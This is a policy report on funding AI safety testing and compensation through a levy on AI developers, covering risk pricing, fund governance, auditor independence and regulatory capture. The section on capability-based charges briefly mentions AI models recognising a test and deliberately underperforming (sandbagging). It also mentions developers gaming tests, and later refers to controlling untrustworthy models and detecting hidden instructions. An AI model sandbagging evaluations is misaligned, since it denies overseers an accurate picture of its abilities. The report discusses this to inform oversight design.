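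Knowing that others will pay may also make a developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. As Friedman argues, requiring the responsible company to spend everything it has first would limit this. He considers exempting a company that might be close to an important safety discovery, because its collapse could send its staff and models to less responsible owners, but any large developer would claim to be such a company. His other safeguards, including making the rescued company repay its rivals over time, would help only if that company recovered.

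Evidence from insurance is discouraging, because sharing losses didn't make the surviving insurers effective at policing each other's risks. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in 1997 that shareholder-owned insurers in the United States moved into riskier investments after their states created guaranty associations, while insurers owned by their policyholders didn't. The associations generally charged insurers based on the premiums they collected rather than their risk, so a scheme with good risk weights might do better.

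Friedman's proposal also needs a cap on what each surviving company can owe. If the developer that owed $30 billion in the example could pay only $20 billion, it would fail too, and the other two would have to pay another $10 billion between them. State guaranty associations prevent one failure from causing others by limiting yearly charges, often to about 2 percent of an insurer's premiums. If charges on AI developers were limited to the same share of revenue, two developers with combined revenue of $108 billion a year would pay at most $2.2 billion a year, and victims could wait decades for the rest of $60 billion.

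Joint liability can also divert money from victims to legal disputes. Under Superfund, the EPA can often demand the whole cost of cleaning up a site from one company that used it, and that company then sues the others for their shares. Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the research organisation RAND found in 1992 that 88 percent of insurers' Superfund spending in 1989 went to lawyers and other transaction costs. For five very large industrial companies, the figure was 21 percent. Fixed shares would prevent some of these disputes, but developers would still fight over who caused an accident and how much damage it did.

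If a loss exceeds the combined assets of all the developers, no formula for dividing it among them can cover it in full. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and the surviving companies could not pay for a disaster on that scale. The law should state the maximum the scheme could pay, as the oil-spill treaties do, and whether the government would cover any of the remainder.

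## How AI risk differs from the risks these models were built for

Levies on banks, oil importers and reactor owners depend on conditions that AI mostly lacks. An AI levy can be designed to cope with the missing record of past losses, the speed of AI development, the small number of payers and the overlap between safety research and product research. The possible size of the worst losses is a harder problem because it rules out a levy as the main source of compensation. People who never pay the levy can also cause harm, which weakens the argument that it charges those responsible.

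### Charging by risk without a loss record

The EU's bank fund can charge a risky bank almost twice as much as a safe one of the same size. Half of a bank's risk score reflects its exposure to losses, including how much capital it holds, and a fifth reflects how stable and varied its funding is. Regulators have seen many banks fail, so they know that low capital and unstable funding are warning signs.

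Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI developers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, relies on assumed loss scenarios because insurers have no systematic history of claims. Expert opinion varies too much to replace that data. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. A charge based on the 25 percent estimate would be five times as large as one based on the median.

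A levy could instead charge more for models with dangerous capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act already uses computing thresholds and capability assessments to decide which developers have extra duties. But if a developer had to pay more once tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would lose money by testing thoroughly. It could run weak tests, train the model to do badly on published tests, or split the dangerous skills between two models that each stay below the threshold. The model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

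Audit results would measure a developer's precautions as well as its model's abilities. If they set charges within the bank fund's range of weights, a developer with a basic bill of $100 million would pay between $80 million and $150 million, so a favourable audit could save it up to $70 million a year. A developer that chose its own auditor could look for a lenient one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should have to demonstrate safety, and that governments need enough expertise to check their claims. A levy would therefore have to pay for testers for some years before it could use their results to set charges.

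Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem and handled it fairly well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers also inspected each site and raised the premium where they found problems, and their ratings tended to agree with the regulator's reports.

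This success has limits as a precedent. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so some premiums in the 1981 study may already have reflected it. The insurers also capped what they would pay, so they never had to price the worst accidents. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurers are reasonably good at pricing dangers they have thought of but fail badly with those they haven't. American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion.

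American deposit insurance also operated without good risk weights at first. It began in the 1930s and charged all banks the same rate until 1993. An AI levy could likewise start with charges based on size. Trout points out that such crude measures can discourage a company from expanding a risky activity but give it little reason to carry out the activity more carefully.

The levy could later add small adjustments for things an inspector can check directly, such as whether a developer gave outside testers access, reported incidents on time and protected its model weights. It should charge extra for withholding evidence but not for a bad test result, so a developer never pays more because it found a danger. If the adjustments were limited to 10 percent either way, cheating on a $100 million bill would save at most $20 million. The EU allowed for gradual change in its *Delegated act on ex ante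 contributions*, where it expected to revise the range of bank weights, and perhaps widen it, after some experience.

### Losses too large to compensate

Oil-spill and bank funds pay out after something goes wrong, and their designers could roughly estimate the payouts. The worst AI accidents could cost far more than any fund would hold. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, about a sixth of the estimated $125 billion of damage caused by Hurricane Katrina. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that private insurers will cope with catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions, but describes larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as nearly impossible to insure.

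A levy raising $362 million a year would take 55 years to accumulate even $20 billion, ignoring interest. Large developers could probably pay that much themselves. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could absorb a $20 billion liability but that many start-ups could not. He thought Anthropic might manage by raising more money, and it has since raised four times the $20 billion by selling shares to the public.

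Levy money should therefore go to prevention first. Suppose a fund receives $400 million a year and the accident it most fears would cost $1 trillion. Ten years of saving would cover 0.4 percent of the loss. If the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $10 billion a year. Spending the $400 million on prevention would then break even if it cut that chance to 0.96 percent. If the annual chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $100 million a year, and even preventing the accident entirely would not justify the budget. The case for prevention depends on a probability that nobody knows, although testing also catches smaller and more common faults.

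Compensation also can't undo deaths or the spread of copied model weights. Faivre and Cen argue that when harm is hard to reverse, a corrective tax should apply early, where companies develop the technology. The same reasoning favours funding tests before release over helping victims afterwards.

Victims would still need a separate source of money. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American reactor operators to carry insurance and provided government support for losses beyond it. Trout proposes that the few most advanced AI developers each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. The insurance would come from a specialised insurer, which the developers could own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

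Such insurance would be expensive. Insurers told Trout that a policy covering a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of its limit each year. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, as much as the larger levy bills in the earlier four-company example. Trout expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million, so the government would have to press the industry or its insurers to form a pool. A levy fund could keep a small reserve for emergency help, but the law should stop it from paying compensation out of the testing budget.

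### Slow funds and fast models

According to the Council of the EU, the euro area had eight years to fill its bank fund, and other EU countries had until the end of 2024 to fill theirs. The Single Resolution Board's *Third year SRB will not impose Single Resolution Fund levies* reports that the euro area's fund held more than €81 billion at the end of 2025. Banks changed slowly enough for this schedule to work, since thin capital was as dangerous at the end of the eight years as at the beginning.

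The rules for the bank fund are still in dispute more than ten years after banks began paying. MLex's *EU bank-resolution authority erred in calculating bank levies, court opinion says* (2026) reports that an adviser to the EU's top court found that the Board had calculated its levies unlawfully because it exceeded a yearly limit of 12.5 percent while trying to reach its target. The adviser, whose opinion doesn't bind the court, also found that the Council had gone beyond its powers in setting the method for individual contributions.

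AI models change much faster. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May that the length of tasks models can complete 80 percent of the time was doubling about every four months. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the trend is uncertain for the newest models.

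Britain gave ministers the power to charge gambling companies 20 years before it collected the first payments. Even the last stage, from the 2023 consultation to the start of the levy in April 2025, took more than a year. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. At that rate, officials might consult on a levy when the best models can do two-hour tasks and send the first bills a year later, when the best models can do 16-hour tasks.

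Most of the British delay was political. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes can take effect faster than many new kinds of regulation, because companies already know how to pay them and governments know how to audit them. An existing office could send out the bills for an AI levy, as one will for New York's fee.

Besides allowing its thresholds to be revised, the law should define the fund's purposes and who approves its budget, but let the testers change their methods without new legislation. The fund should also spend most of its income as it arrives, because money saved for eight years cannot address the risks from models released in the meantime. With those changes, the speed of AI development is no reason to reject a levy.

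### A handful of payers

In 2017, 3,512 institutions paid €6.6 billion into the bank fund, according to the Single Resolution Board. The average was about €1.9 million, although large banks paid much more. If only OpenAI and Anthropic paid an AI levy, in proportion to their third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would pay 63 percent of it.

With so few companies, a fund can't rely on spreading risk between them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses as a condition for insurability, because separate accidents average out over a large group. There are too few AI developers for this even if their risks were independent, and in practice they depend on many of the same investors and chip suppliers. Trout describes how the Three Mile Island and Fukushima accidents damaged the whole nuclear industry in each country, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several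 years. A serious AI accident could likewise reduce the levy's income just when investigators needed more money, even if every company kept paying.

The levy would be easy to collect because few companies would pay it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes frontier development as "relatively legible to the law" because so few companies do it. Billing five companies would take hardly any staff, and auditors could examine each company's accounts in detail. Trout adds that an insurer with a few large customers has more reason to study each one closely. The same would be true of a public fund.

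Like the American audit regulator's fee, the levy could also draw on a wider group, such as cloud companies and the largest business users of AI. Suppose developers paid 70 percent of a $400 million budget and 200 other companies paid the remaining $120 million, or $600,000 each. If an accident halved the developers' payments, the fund would lose 35 percent of its income, instead of the 50 percent it would lose if developers paid for everything. The legislature could also guarantee a minimum budget for investigations.

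### Research that also improves the product

AI safety research often improves the product, whereas California's tobacco-funded research was unlikely to help companies make a more popular cigarette. Models sometimes present invented claims as fact (hallucination), and Trout points out that a company that solved this problem would prevent many accidents and gain a large advantage over its competitors. Another example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which helps models follow instructions and has become central to building commercial systems.

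A levy that paid for work such as reducing hallucinations could return money to the developers who paid it. If a fund gave developers $10 million for this work, and they would have spent $8 million on it anyway, the grant would buy only $2 million of extra research and the other $8 million would be a subsidy. The research might also make models useful enough for companies to use them for riskier jobs.

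Trout argues that developers are more likely to neglect rare catastrophes because preventing them attracts few customers. He cites a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question listed biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, a similar share wanted higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The evidence is weak, since a small change in wording can affect answers and the survey didn't measure what companies spend.

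The fund should therefore ask applicants why a developer wouldn't pay for the work itself. Better uses of the money include tests for dangerous abilities, ways to control models that might be untrustworthy, and attempts to build systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Trout doubts that even a specialised insurer would pay for entirely new ways of building AI with no bearing on its customers' existing products, so a levy could pay for them instead. Publishing the results would prevent one developer from keeping the benefit to itself, though the fund would have to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. Developers could pay part of the cost of any project likely to improve their products.

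Extra research money may also achieve less than expected. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable models, and customers. In the model, when much of the progress in safety happens without dedicated computing power, adding more for safety achieves relatively little, and slowing research on more capable models helps by giving that progress more time. If real laboratories work this way, rules that slow development could do more for safety than a levy that leaves the pace unchanged, though the levy could still be worth having to fund testing and investigations.

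### Harm caused by people who never pay

American power companies paid for the disposal of waste from their own reactors. But AI can cause harm through people who wouldn't pay the levy, including a fraudster using a chatbot, a thief who steals model weights, someone who downloads an open-weight model, or a developer in another country. A levy on domestic developers doesn't make any of these people more careful.

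Insurers struggle to price or control the harm hackers do, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects them always to have the same problem with criminal misuse of AI. It concludes that insurance can't replace law enforcement. Developers can close a criminal's account if the model runs on their own computers, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that they often can't monitor how people use open-weight models.

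The fund should therefore spend part of its money on protection that works whoever the attacker is. It could pay to repair flaws in widely used free software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals recover from cyberattacks. This would partly correct a problem Faivre and Cen describe, in which developers profit from more powerful models while the victims of cyberattacks pay for most of the damage.

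The fund should also test models whose developers don't pay the levy. Testers don't need a developer's permission to examine an open-weight model, and they can often use foreign models as ordinary customers. The companies that pay would then subsidise tests of their competitors' products. If testing each model cost $2 million and four of the models came from developers outside the levy, the subsidy would be $8 million.

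Taxpayers could reasonably cover those tests and much of the protective work. A domestic developer has some responsibility for thefts that better security would have prevented, but almost none for a model that someone else built abroad. If most of the danger turned out to come from foreign models, general taxation would be a fairer way to pay for protection than a levy on domestic developers.

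## Who controls the fund and decides what it buys

Somebody has to decide how to divide a levy among testing domestic models, testing foreign ones and repairing free software. Developers, ministers and researchers will all want a say, and each stands to gain from the decision. A law that creates a fund therefore has to assign four powers: appointing the leaders, setting the budget, choosing who gets the money and checking what the money achieved.

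### Four possible homes

| Home | Who appoints the leaders | Who sets the budget | Who awards the money | Who checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government department | Ministers or the president | Legislature | Officials | State auditors and legislative committees |
| Arm's-length body | Usually ministers, for fixed terms | Ministers or a supervising regulator | The body's staff and expert panels | State auditors and outside reviewers |
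| Industry body under public supervision | Mostly the member companies | The body, with a regulator's approval | Staff and industry committees | The regulator |
| Independent non-profit | Its founders, then its own board | Its board, within what funders give | Staff and expert panels | Private accountants and funders |

A department can start quickly because it already has staff, buildings and legal powers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons among the American government's advantages, though its agencies would first need clearances and agreements to share them. She adds that a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a private profession built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. But a department is vulnerable to politics. The American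 testing centre lost one director within days of hiring him, and funding from a levy would not have prevented that.

An arm's-length body puts some distance between ministers and individual decisions. Ministers appoint the board of UK Research and Innovation, which leads on research for the gambling levy, and set its total budget. A 2017 law also requires them to respect the principle that experts should judge individual research proposals. An American version would have less protection from a president. By law, a president can often remove members of such bodies only for neglecting or abusing their office. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two dismissed board members out of office while they sued, although he had given no such reason for removing them.

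In 1968, American electricity companies founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that operates under public supervision. After a blackout cut off about 50 million people in 2003, Congress made the corporation's standards binding, subject to approval by the federal energy regulator. The members elect trustees independent of the companies, and the regulator approves the budget. The regulator can reject a standard or order the corporation to write one, but it can't write one itself. This arrangement brings in engineers who understand the grid. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum would be the obvious candidate for such a role, but a handful of companies would then elect the people who inspect them.

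The Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit founded in 1980, studies air pollution from vehicles. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core budget. One committee chooses the studies and a separate one reviews the results. In 2000 the institute published a re-analysis that confirmed the main findings of two disputed American studies linking fine particles to early deaths. Its history shows that industry money can pay for unwelcome research when neither funder chooses the projects. But a non-profit can't compel a company to pay or hand over data.

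An arm's-length public body suits a compulsory levy best, because it can have legal powers without taking daily instructions from ministers. It could leave tests that need classified information to a government department and give non-profits long research contracts. A non-profit fund could also start before any legislation passes, as Koivula and Tlaie propose.

### The AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fund that would choose and pay the organisations that test AI models, so that developers would no longer pay their assessors directly. The money would come from developers' pooled contributions, and philanthropists could add to it. The Frontier Model Forum could supply the opening capital by enlarging its AI Safety Fund.

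An independent non-profit would run the pool and take advice from companies and civil society. This would reduce the antitrust risk that can arise when competitors pool money for a shared service. If developers chose assessors together, for example, they could quietly agree never to hire a strict one. Keeping developers out of individual appointments removes most of the opportunity to do this. A compulsory levy would reduce the risk further, since the companies would not have to agree on anything with each other.

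To qualify, an assessor would need a record of finding faults by attacking models and strong security of its own. The fund would keep a list of approved test methods and revise it as the technology changed. Industry, academics and non-profits would help write these requirements. Koivula and Tlaie also want a second person to check important work, secure ways to examine a model without exposing its weights, and a protected channel for assessors to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Recognised accreditation bodies would later take over certifying assessors.

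An assessor would have to hand each developer over to another assessor after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie take this idea from the rules for British listed companies, which must invite bids for their audits at least every ten years and change auditors at least every 20. Those periods are far too long for AI, but shorter ones would be hard to manage with so few assessors. If only two organisations could test for biological risks, they would swap clients, and each would spend months learning an unfamiliar system. The fund could instead rotate the lead evaluators every two or three years and keep the same organisation until more competitors existed.

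The best evidence for such a pool comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year trial with 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely, and the factories cut their pollution.

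The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much the pool would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than deception in an AI model, where two teams may disagree because they used different methods. An AI fund should still copy the repeat checks. If it paid for 20 evaluations at $2 million each, having a second team redo a tenth of the work would cost about $4 million.

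The plan has two gaps that a law could fill. It doesn't settle who would appoint the non-profit's board. And because contributions are voluntary, a developer that disliked its assessor could stop paying into the fund, which is the kind of threat Koivula and Tlaie want to remove.

### Who hires the auditor now

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits, but its law still has developers hire their own auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must retain an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act and whether its internal controls work. It must have expertise in frontier AI safety and follow accepted auditing standards.

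Under Illinois's frontier AI law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, reports that the bill allows no other financial interest between the two and that the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a short summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

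These rules protect an auditor's fee for the current year but not for later years. Suppose an audit pays $5 million a year and a satisfied developer would normally renew the contract for four more years. An auditor that reports a serious fault still collects this year's $5 million but risks losing $20 million in later work. The legislature could fix this by having a public fund choose the auditor and bill the developer, which would not require rewriting the act's safety duties.

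California and New York did not require independent audits as of July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compared them with Illinois. As drafted in 2025, California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Although a register can expose bad auditors, developers can still choose the most lenient one on it.

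The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is looser still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single test method. The companies will develop standards together. On 3 December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

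That timetable leaves less than a month to find qualified firms. Two people in the audit business have objected to the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Stricter rules would bring both writers' firms more business, but the concern is reasonable, because a developer under no legal duty can buy the cheapest audit. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord itself as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

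| Arrangement | Status | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | Proposal | The fund | Developers, through the pool |
| Ball's private certifiers | Proposal | The developer, from a licensed list | Not stated, but probably the developer |
| Illinois audits | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | The developer | Presumably the developer |

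### Private certifiers with a public licence

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a government commission that would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. The commission would consist of officials, such as the director of NIST, and members chosen by Congress and the president. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

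Ball wants the certifiers to compete so that they try new methods and keep their costs down. Competition could also reward leniency, so he would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients.

Closing a certifier is a strong threat but may be hard to carry out. If five developers used two certifiers, closing one could expose two or three of the largest AI companies to lawsuits on the same day, including companies that had done nothing wrong. A commission would hesitate to do this, much as governments hesitate to let a large bank fail. It would also need milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients.

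A levy could pay for the plan's commission and for repeat tests of the certifiers' work. It could also pay the certifiers at fixed rates, so they could compete on method but not on price. Developers would still tend to pick lenient certifiers, though, unless the commission assigned a certifier to each developer.

### The commission in Sanders's bill

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced on 18 June as S. 4825, sets out a governing body in more detail than any other American proposal. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, but its rules are worth studying because anyone who designs a safety fund will face many of the same choices.

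The bill text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office would create a seven-member commission inside the Treasury. The president would appoint members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. No more than four could belong to the same party. Separate seats would go to people with experience of labour, large investment funds, AI, privacy and public safety.

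The president would have to choose from seven lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. If one party led both chambers, it would write all seven, and the minority's only formal role would be to be consulted on five of the seats. The bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes one seat as for AI safety expertise, but the bill itself would accept anyone with experience of developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former product manager could qualify.

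The bill's conflict-of-interest rules for commissioners are strict. Commissioners would have to sell their shares in the AI companies the bill covers, and their spouses and dependants could not hold any either. Commissioners could not have worked for such a company in the two years before joining, or work for one in the five years after leaving. These employment bans do not cover the staff, who would do most of the analysis.

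The commission would pay its running costs from the fund, and Congress would decide how to spend the rest. Sanders estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, and 5 percent of that, or $350 billion, would be available each year. A $400 million operating budget would be about 0.1 percent of the annual amount. Legislators would be unlikely to notice whether the commission spent that sum well, so a safety fund that covered its running costs in the same way would need a separate limit on them.

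The commission would also vote the public's shares and send representatives to the companies' boards, where they would promote public safety, worker welfare, competition, the environment and financial solvency. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* objects that directors who vote against a company's financial interests would damage the fund they serve. The danger for safety is instead that a commission responsible for payments to every American would have a strong reason not to delay a profitable model. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also identifies a problem for competition when one public body votes on the boards of several rivals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies, but a violation might be hard to prove. A safety fund should adopt the commission's limits on party membership and outside interests, and own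 no part of the companies it tests.

### When the payers hold the models and the staff

Any industry can capture its regulators, but AI developers have unusual advantages. They own the models and training records that testers need to see, and they employ most of the people who know how to interpret them. Under a levy, developers would also be the fund's main source of income. The people running the fund could therefore come to share the developers' views even if nobody offered them a bribe.

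Board seats are the most visible way for developers to influence the fund. Developers' engineers know which tests are practical, so the fund should hear from them, but it can do so through a non-voting advisory panel that publishes its advice. The law should also count recent employees of developers as industry members. If a nine-member board has three seats for levy payers and two of the other members left a developer last year, people with current or recent ties to the industry hold a majority.

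Giving a fund technical advice can bring as much influence as having a vote. Khan examined a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, under which the American testing centre would develop some of its methods with the companies it tested. She observes that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. She recommends public consultation and a stated reason for every change. These steps slow revision, so the fund could adopt an urgent test immediately and consult on it afterwards.

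A legal right of access would also protect evaluators, who might otherwise soften their reports to keep getting access to new models. The law should set a daily fine for delay and list what a developer must provide, such as the model before release, a version without its safeguards and the relevant training logs. Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois will give auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what a company has published. Because those audits concern compliance, this access may not include running new tests on a model. Khan suggests that developers also file unredacted reports with a regulator, so that someone can check what was removed from the public versions.

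It is harder to restrict staff from leaving for developers without making recruitment impossible. An evaluator who takes a public job at $200,000 when she could earn $600,000 at a developer gives up $400,000 a year. If she stays for two years and the law then bars her from every developer for five, she may also have no job in her specialty for those five years. Few people would accept these terms. A five-year ban makes sense for a handful of board members, but for technical staff, a ban of six to twelve months on joining a company they had tested would be more realistic, with the fund paying part of their salary during the ban. Technical staff should also stop work on a company's models as soon as they discuss a job there.

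Recruits may also have ties to their former employers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, which makes an immediate-sale rule unworkable for anyone leaving a private developer. The fund could keep these recruits away from their former employer's models until they have sold. Ball suggests banning recent industry employees from certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. A 40 percent cap would let a body with 160 staff employ up to 64 people from industry, enough to bring in current knowledge without letting one company's habits dominate.

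Better pay would reduce the incentive for staff to leave for industry. Sanders's bill would free the commission from the normal civil-service grades but cap staff pay at level V of the government's executive scale, about $185,000 in 2026. That is only slightly more than NIST offers for its better-paid technical posts. A fund could pay a limited number of specialists more and publish their salaries by grade. This would likely draw criticism, since politicians who wanted to shrink the American audit regulator attacked its high salaries.

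### Dividing the budget

A fund has to divide its money among testing, research, facilities and reserves. Testing is urgent and produces reports that ministers can point to, so it tends to take money from research that may take ten years. A law can prevent this by giving each purpose a fixed share, but the shares soon become outdated. After a serious accident, for example, investigators might need money that the law had reserved for new buildings.

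Minimum shares are more flexible. Suppose a $400 million fund must spend at least 40 percent on testing and investigations, 20 percent on research and 10 percent on facilities, and put 5 percent into reserves. That commits $300 million and leaves $100 million for the board to allocate each year. The board could put $60 million of this into research in a quiet year, or give all $100 million to investigators after an accident, without cutting any programme below its minimum. The reserve contribution could stop once the reserve covered about a year of salaries.

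Within each share, the fund must choose how to buy the work.

- Open calls invite anyone to propose a project, and reviewers pick the best. They bring in unfamiliar ideas, but they use up a lot of researchers' time. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated in 2013 that Australian scientists had spent the equivalent of 550 working years on proposals for one round of medical grants, in which about a fifth succeeded. AI safety has too few specialists for that. A two-page first stage would spare most of them the full application.
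- Standing laboratories keep a team, its machines and its methods together for years. They suit secure testing and accident investigation, where a new team would lose months. But a laboratory can grow stale, and closing it is painful. The US government handles this by paying universities and non-profits to run certain research centres under agreements of up to five years, and it reviews the need for each centre before it renews.
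- Prizes pay only for success. They work when judges can recognise a solution. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used programs, so they could score the results exactly. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Nobody could judge a prize for proving that a model is honest in the same way, because no answer sheet exists.

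Most testing money should therefore go to standing laboratories, and most research money should be awarded through open calls, with longer grants for groups that have already done good work. A few percent could fund prizes for narrow problems, such as detecting an instruction that testers have hidden in a model. The people who award the money should not also judge what it achieved. The fund could divide these jobs between two committees, as the Health Effects Institute does, and a state auditor could check the accounts.

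### Money that goes elsewhere

Reserving money in law doesn't guarantee that a government will spend it as promised. State and local governments in the US collect a monthly charge from most phone customers to fund the 911 emergency service. The Federal Communications Commission calculated that states diverted more than $1.275 billion of this money between 2012 and 2018. Many did so openly. New York law, for example, sends roughly 40 percent of the state's phone surcharge to its general budget.

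Congress tried to discourage states from diverting their 911 fees by denying federal 911 grants to those that did, but the penalty was too small to deter diversion. In 2019 the grants came to about $109 million for 34 states and two tribal nations, or some $3 million each, while New York was diverting tens of millions of dollars a year. A levy law could set a larger penalty by letting companies stop paying, or claim refunds, for as long as a court found that the government was misusing the proceeds. New York's new fee on AI developers is less tempting to divert than its phone surcharge because it covers only actual costs and should leave no surplus.

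Congress protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, in a different way, by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, without a yearly vote. The limit was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two in May 2024.

Nine months later the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request money for the next quarter, saying the bureau already held about $712 million. In July 2025 Congress lowered the limit to 6.5 percent, which cut the maximum the bureau could draw by 46 percent. Government lawyers argued in November that it could draw nothing while the Federal Reserve was making losses. A federal judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and Vought requested money again in January 2026.

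Congress designed the bureau's funding to survive a hostile legislature, but didn't protect it from a director who didn't want the money. An AI fund could avoid this weakness if the law made transfers automatic and required a multi-member board to approve any refusal. The law could also require the fund to publish a minimum number of evaluations each year, so that an outsider could show in court that the fund had stopped doing its job.

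### Passing the levy without its governing body

If American lawmakers passed a levy by simple majority, through budget reconciliation, the bill would also be subject to the Byrd rule, which keeps out policy unrelated to the budget. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid, and overriding the rule takes 60 of the 100 votes.

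The rate of a safety levy would probably pass this test, because it raises money. So would a sum for NIST to spend on testing. Rules on who sits on the board, where former staff may work and what developers must show to testers would be much more likely to fail. In Sanders's bill, the tax might stay while most of the commission's rules were removed. A government that relied on reconciliation could end up with a well-funded body with no right to see a model and no protection against capture.

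In 2025 the parliamentarian objected under the Byrd rule to abolishing the audit regulator and to cutting the consumer bureau's funding limit to zero, but a smaller cut to 6.5 percent went through. The rule may therefore make a body harder to abolish as well as harder to create, though any majority could still cut its income. The parliamentarian also accepted a version of a ban on state AI laws written as a condition on federal broadband money, but senators removed it by 99 votes to one.

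Given that last ruling, Congress might partly get round the problem by attaching conditions to the levy's proceeds, such as paying only assessors that hold no shares in developers, though the parliamentarian might still object. Congress could then seek 60 Senate votes for the access rights and the board. Until those passed, the safest course would be to pay the existing centre small annual sums and hold the rest in a reserved account.

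## Charging companies across borders

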